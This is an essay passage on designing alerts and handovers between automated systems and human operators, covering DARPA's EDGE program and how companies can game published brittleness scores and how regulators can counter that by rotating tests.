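Designers can use a measure of reserve to decide how early to alert a person. If a system uses up its reserve at a rate *r*, the person needs a time *t* to take over, and recovery then takes a reserve of *m*, the alert should sound when the reserve falls to

$$R_{\text{alert}}=rt+m$$

In the earlier example of an airplane with ice on one wing, the autopilot uses another 10 percent of its control range each minute. If the pilot needs two minutes to understand the problem and 10 percent of the range to correct it, the alert should sound with 30 percent left, after seven minutes. An alert at 10 percent would come after nine minutes, and the pilot would be ready only after the airplane had started to roll.

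The designer has to choose *r* and *t* cautiously. If ice could build up twice as fast, the alert has to sound at 50 percent. The participants in Eraslan and colleagues' handover experiment were waiting for the alert, so their response times are too short to use as *t* for a pilot busy with another task.

An earlier alert also means more false alarms. Suppose calling in ten helpers for an hour costs the robotaxi company $400, and a fleet collapse costs it $40,000. If the helpers always arrive in time to prevent the collapse, calling them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collapse is above 1 percent. At exactly 1 percent, 99 calls out of 100 would be unnecessary. The calls would still cover their cost on average, but helpers who have come in 99 times for nothing may respond more slowly the next time.

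A false alarm can do more damage if it forces an unprepared person to take control. Suppose that in 1 million flights, the autopilot would reach the limit of its control range in 100, and that 40 of these would end in a serious loss of control if the pilot got no warning. An early alert reduces the 40 to 5, but it also sounds unnecessarily on 1 percent of the other flights, forcing about 10,000 pilots to take over without knowing why. If one in 200 of these pilots loses control, the false alarms cause 50 incidents, and the total rises from 40 to 55. If only one in 1,000 does, the total falls to 15. Whether the alert makes flying safer therefore depends on how well pilots cope with unnecessary handovers.

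One remedy is to separate the warning from the transfer of control. At 50 percent reserve, a display could show the pilot that the autopilot is working against a growing roll to the left. The autopilot would keep flying until the pilot chose to take over, or until waiting longer became more dangerous than a hurried handoff. Designers can test such choices. The US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, tested automation that responded to the workload of 24 Army aviators. It compared voluntary handoffs with forced ones, and displays that explained the automation with displays that did not.

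The display should include a graph of the reserve as well as a light that comes on at 50 percent. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend icons and pop-up messages for simple, predictable situations, and continuous, always-visible graphs for complex, uncertain ones. A graph of the last ten minutes would show the pilot how fast the reserve is shrinking, and might reveal an unusual pattern before any alert.

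### DARPA's EDGE program

In 2021, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, set out to develop tools for designing such interfaces through a program called Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility (EDGE). In DARPA's *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021), the program manager, Bart Russell, explained that designers had been trying to reduce operators' workload, and that the easiest way was to show them less information. An operator who sees less has a harder time adapting when the automation fails. For example, a screen that marks every enemy with the same red icon hides how uncertain each identification is.

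DARPA's call for proposals, *Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility (EDGE)* (2021), planned four years of work on three kinds of tool. The first would predict from a draft design how well operators would perform and what kinds of errors they would make. The second would help designers combine displays, sounds and other signals into one interface without conflicts. The third was a simulator that a team could quickly rearrange to try out an interface under realistic pressure. In all the tests, one person would command a craft and up to four autonomous vehicles.

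DARPA planned a test about every six months, each with a failure or unexpected condition. It told bidders to budget for at least 30 participants in person and 90 online. The predictions were supposed to be 75 percent accurate by the end of the first phase and 95 percent accurate by the end of the final phase. By then, modeling a new system was supposed to take three days instead of a month. In the final phase, an engineer chosen by the government would use the tools to show that they worked for people other than their inventors.

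Space Daily's *Raytheon Intelligence and Space to improve human machine teaming* (2022) reported that a team led by Raytheon BBN had received an 18-month contract, partly to turn Woods's theory into something designers could use. Charles River Analytics' *PERCEPTS* describes software that scores an early interface design on how well it supports situational awareness and suggests components to add or remove.

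DARPA's web page for the program, *EDGE*, lists the program as complete but gives no test results, and there appears to be no published evaluation of the tools. The 75 and 95 percent figures are therefore only targets.

The plan also had weak points. It treated the lumberjack effect, the disputed claim that more automation makes failures worse, as an established fact. It also set no numerical target for operators' ability to adapt, which gave the program its name, and left a panel to judge it. The plan did set a target of at least 90 percent for the accuracy of operators' awareness, but awareness is a poor substitute for adaptation because an operator can understand exactly what has gone wrong and still have no means of fixing it.

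### Monitoring in operation

A design decision can become wrong after the system enters service. If a company buys design A when 5 percent of cases are hard and that share later rises to 15 percent, A's average score drops to 86.3, while design B would have scored 89.3. The company should therefore track the share of hard cases as well as the system's performance.

The robotaxi company should track how many helpers are free and how many cars each one covers. It also needs to know how many on-call helpers it can count on, which it can learn by calling them in without notice a few times a year. If ten are on the list but only six arrive within half an hour, it should plan for six.

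Software updates are another reason to measure brittleness again. The National Academies note that most safety standards already require companies to retest and recertify a system after a change. They expect that these requirements will need to expand for machine learning, to cover continual model updates and changes in the conditions of use.

### When a published score becomes the target

Publishing a brittleness score gives companies a reason to improve it, but they can do so without making their systems less brittle. For example, if a robotaxi company's score counts how many of its cars' requests for help are answered within three minutes, the company could tell its helpers to send "stay where you are" just before the three minutes are up. This would raise the score while leaving cars stopped in intersections.

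A company can also raise its score honestly and still end up worse off. Suppose ten kinds of event are equally likely to disrupt a fleet, and the fleet fails in 40 percent of events of each kind. Every ten weeks of engineering on one kind halves the fleet's failure rate for that kind. The company has 100 weeks of engineering time, and the published test covers only four of the ten kinds.

| | Ten weeks on each of the ten | 25 weeks on each of the four tested |
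|---|---|---|
| Success in tested events | 80% | 93% |
| Success in untested events | 80% | 60% |
| Published score | 80% | 93% |
| Success across all events | 80% | 73% |

Preparing for the test raises the company's score by 13 points but lowers its real performance by seven. Nobody has cheated, and the engineers have reduced failures in all four tested events. But the fleet now performs much better in familiar conditions than in unfamiliar ones, so it is more likely to collapse when it meets the latter.

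Rotating the tests removes much of this incentive. If the regulator draws four of the ten events at random each year and keeps them secret until the test, a company that has prepared for only four can expect to score 73, while one that has prepared evenly can expect 80. The regulator would draw exactly the four events the first company prepared for only once in 210 tests, on average. DARPA planned something similar for EDGE. Each test would have a different focus, the government would help design the scenarios, and the company that built the scenarios could not compete for the rest of the program.

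Rotation makes it harder to compare results from different years, because one year's events may be easier than another's. The regulator could repeat one or two secret events each year as a reference. Secrecy also makes failures harder to fix, because a company that never learns which event it failed cannot correct the problem. The regulator could publish each event after retiring it.

A regulator can only rotate events that are on its list, and incident reviews can add new ones. For example, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without success in June 2025. A reviewer could have turned that incident into a test of how the hotline would handle six times as many calls, which is about what it faced in the December outage.

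Reviewers should also look at events that ended well, such as when a car stalled and then drove on by itself. Staff will report fewer of these events if each report lowers the company's published score. A regulator could avoid this by leaving voluntary reports out of the score and penalizing companies only for incidents they failed to disclose.
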